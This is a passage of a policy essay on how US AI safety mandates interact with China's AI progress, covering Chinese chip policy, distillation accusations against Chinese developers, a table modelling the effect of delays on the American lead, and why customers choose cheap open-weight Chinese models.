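Beijing has also limited its developers' access to good chips. In September 2025 the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei's engineers in the office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The launch, planned for May 2025, was delayed.

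DeepSeek has since moved further toward Ascend, and Tom's Hardware lists the immaturity of Chinese chips and their software among the reasons Chinese models may fall behind. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips could still succeed later, because Meituan's large model shows that a company can train on Chinese chips alone, and each attempt helps the chipmakers improve. In the short run, though, the policy seems to have delayed DeepSeek by months, longer than any American safety law has delayed an American developer.

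### How followers learn from leaders

Some American methods reach China through ordinary publication, as the transformer did. Rivals can also learn from a release when the developer keeps its methods secret, as they did from OpenAI's o1, which came out four months before DeepSeek released R1.

DeepSeek had to work out its own training method for R1, and Arbel and Tokson suggest that o1's breakthrough moved the contest from chips toward algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, found that R1 did not close the gap completely. The same essay found that open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek took only four months to adopt one idea, but the best Chinese models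 can still be further behind than that overall.

ChinaTalk also lists less formal channels. Chinese developers read American researchers' blog posts, hear gossip from San Francisco, and may benefit from espionage. Better security could prevent espionage, but it would do little about the blog posts or gossip.

Of the ways Chinese developers draw on American work, American companies complain most about distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Those outputs might include worked solutions to mathematics problems or long records of an agent fixing software. A developer that trains on them avoids some of the trial and error that produced them.

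In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running distillation campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, The Business Times reports. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

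Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's improvement and told China's National Business Daily that it came from original changes to the model's architecture. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

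The numbers also give reason to doubt how much Chinese developers' progress depends on these exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the first 16 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that had alarmed Washington the most. If each exchange produced 1,000 useful tokens, DeepSeek would have gained 150 million, or 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to train V3. Even 200 million exchanges would produce only 1.4% of that total. A small number of excellent examples can matter a lot in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, but they can't replace the rest of the work.

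The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation. The explanation is plausible because public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so a developer distilling them would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into cyberattacks than into web design, which more customers pay for.

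The best evidence that distillation matters is that Chinese developers seem to suffer when they lose access to it. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed the date partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This is one anonymous account, and the new rule on foreign data centers took effect in the same month. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each restriction contributed.

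### A two-month delay with a six-month lead

How an American mandate affects the American lead depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American developers. Suppose American developers would reach a given capability level on January 1 and Chinese developers on July 1. A mandate then delays the Americans by two months.

| | Chinese developers copy everything | Half of the delay passes to them | Chinese developers work independently |
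|---|---|---|---|
| Americans reach the level | March 1 | March 1 | March 1 |
| Chinese reach the level | September 1 | August 1 | July 1 |
| American lead | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months |

If Chinese developers can only copy American work, any delay to American developers holds them back too, and the American lead stays at six months. If they work independently, they keep to their original schedule, and the lead shrinks by the full length of the delay. After three such delays, independent Chinese developers would have caught up.

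Copying also increases the safety benefit of a mandate. If a new American model can help criminals break into hospitals' computers, a mandate that delays its release by two months gives hospitals two more months to prepare for it. If Chinese developers are copying American models, hospitals also get two more months before a Chinese open-weight model with the same ability appears.

ChinaTalk estimates that following American work cuts the Chinese lag from 13 or 14 months to six or seven. That estimate doesn't settle how much a delay to American developers would shorten their lead. If following always halves the gap, a two-month delay shortens the lead by one month. If following always saves seven months, the same delay shortens it by the full two months, at least until Chinese developers run short of American work to follow. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and the answer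 probably differs between AI abilities.

How much a mandate shrinks the American lead also depends on what it delays. A limit on American training would shrink the lead more than a release delay of the same length, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on sale.

Whether Chinese developers depend on American models makes almost no difference for a law like SB 53, but it matters for a rule that imposes a wait of months. Opponents of a 90-day wait have to assume that Chinese developers would continue largely unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they depend on stealing American work. Supporters who argue that China would slow down too need good evidence that it depends on American models, and the evidence on distillation is still thin.

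Security duties could protect the lead over rivals that rely on copying. Suppose the law that causes the two-month delay also makes developers detect distillation and guard their models well enough that copying takes a month longer. The lead over pure copiers would grow from six months to seven, but the lead over independent rivals would still fall to four. SB 53's duty to describe security measures wouldn't achieve this. It might be more useful to require companies to check who opens large accounts, and to share signs of distillation with each other so that a customer banned by Anthropic can't simply move to OpenAI.

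Companies already have a commercial reason to do much of this, and Z.ai's delay suggests that their efforts work to some extent. But strict checks lose a company customers, while part of the benefit goes to its American rivals, so it may check less strictly than would best protect the country's lead. A mandate for such checks could therefore help the United States against China in a way that voluntary action might not.

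### Why customers choose Chinese models

The American share of the world market depends on other things, such as price, and many customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at DeepSeek's advertised prices. Even if a safety law had added 2% to Anthropic's costs and Anthropic had passed the full increase on to customers, repealing the law would cut the average price per task by only about 25 cents.

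Much of this gap comes from comparing a cheap model with an expensive one. CAISI also compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that it rated as similarly capable. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI found that the company's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. American companies can therefore compete on price when they offer small models, and existing safety laws don't prevent this.

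Price matters only once a model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the panic it caused in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money. If they are right, Chinese developers gained customers because their models improved while their prices stayed low.

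Open weights also attract customers, because a company can run the model on its own servers, keep its data there and adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't later change or withdraw it. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai's models are available through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, so customers don't have to deal with a Chinese company. China's proposed export controls might make such arrangements harder for the largest models.

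American developers can publish weights too, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all allow it. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and Google published those of Gemma 4 in 2026. The leading American companies keep their best models closed mainly because they earn more by selling access. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. A larger share of users doesn't necessarily bring in the money to buy more chips.

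If a stricter mandate required developers to monitor how customers use a dangerous model, or to be able to withdraw it, they couldn't legally publish its weights. American companies would then have to leave the market for powerful open models to Chinese companies, unless the law also stopped American cloud providers from hosting the Chinese models.

Safety precautions can also drive customers away even when no law requires them. While Anthropic keeps new frontier models from the general public, customers without access may try Kimi instead. Hugging Face similarly turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its servers. Letting verified security teams use the strongest models would win back some of these customers and do more for American market share than repealing SB 53.
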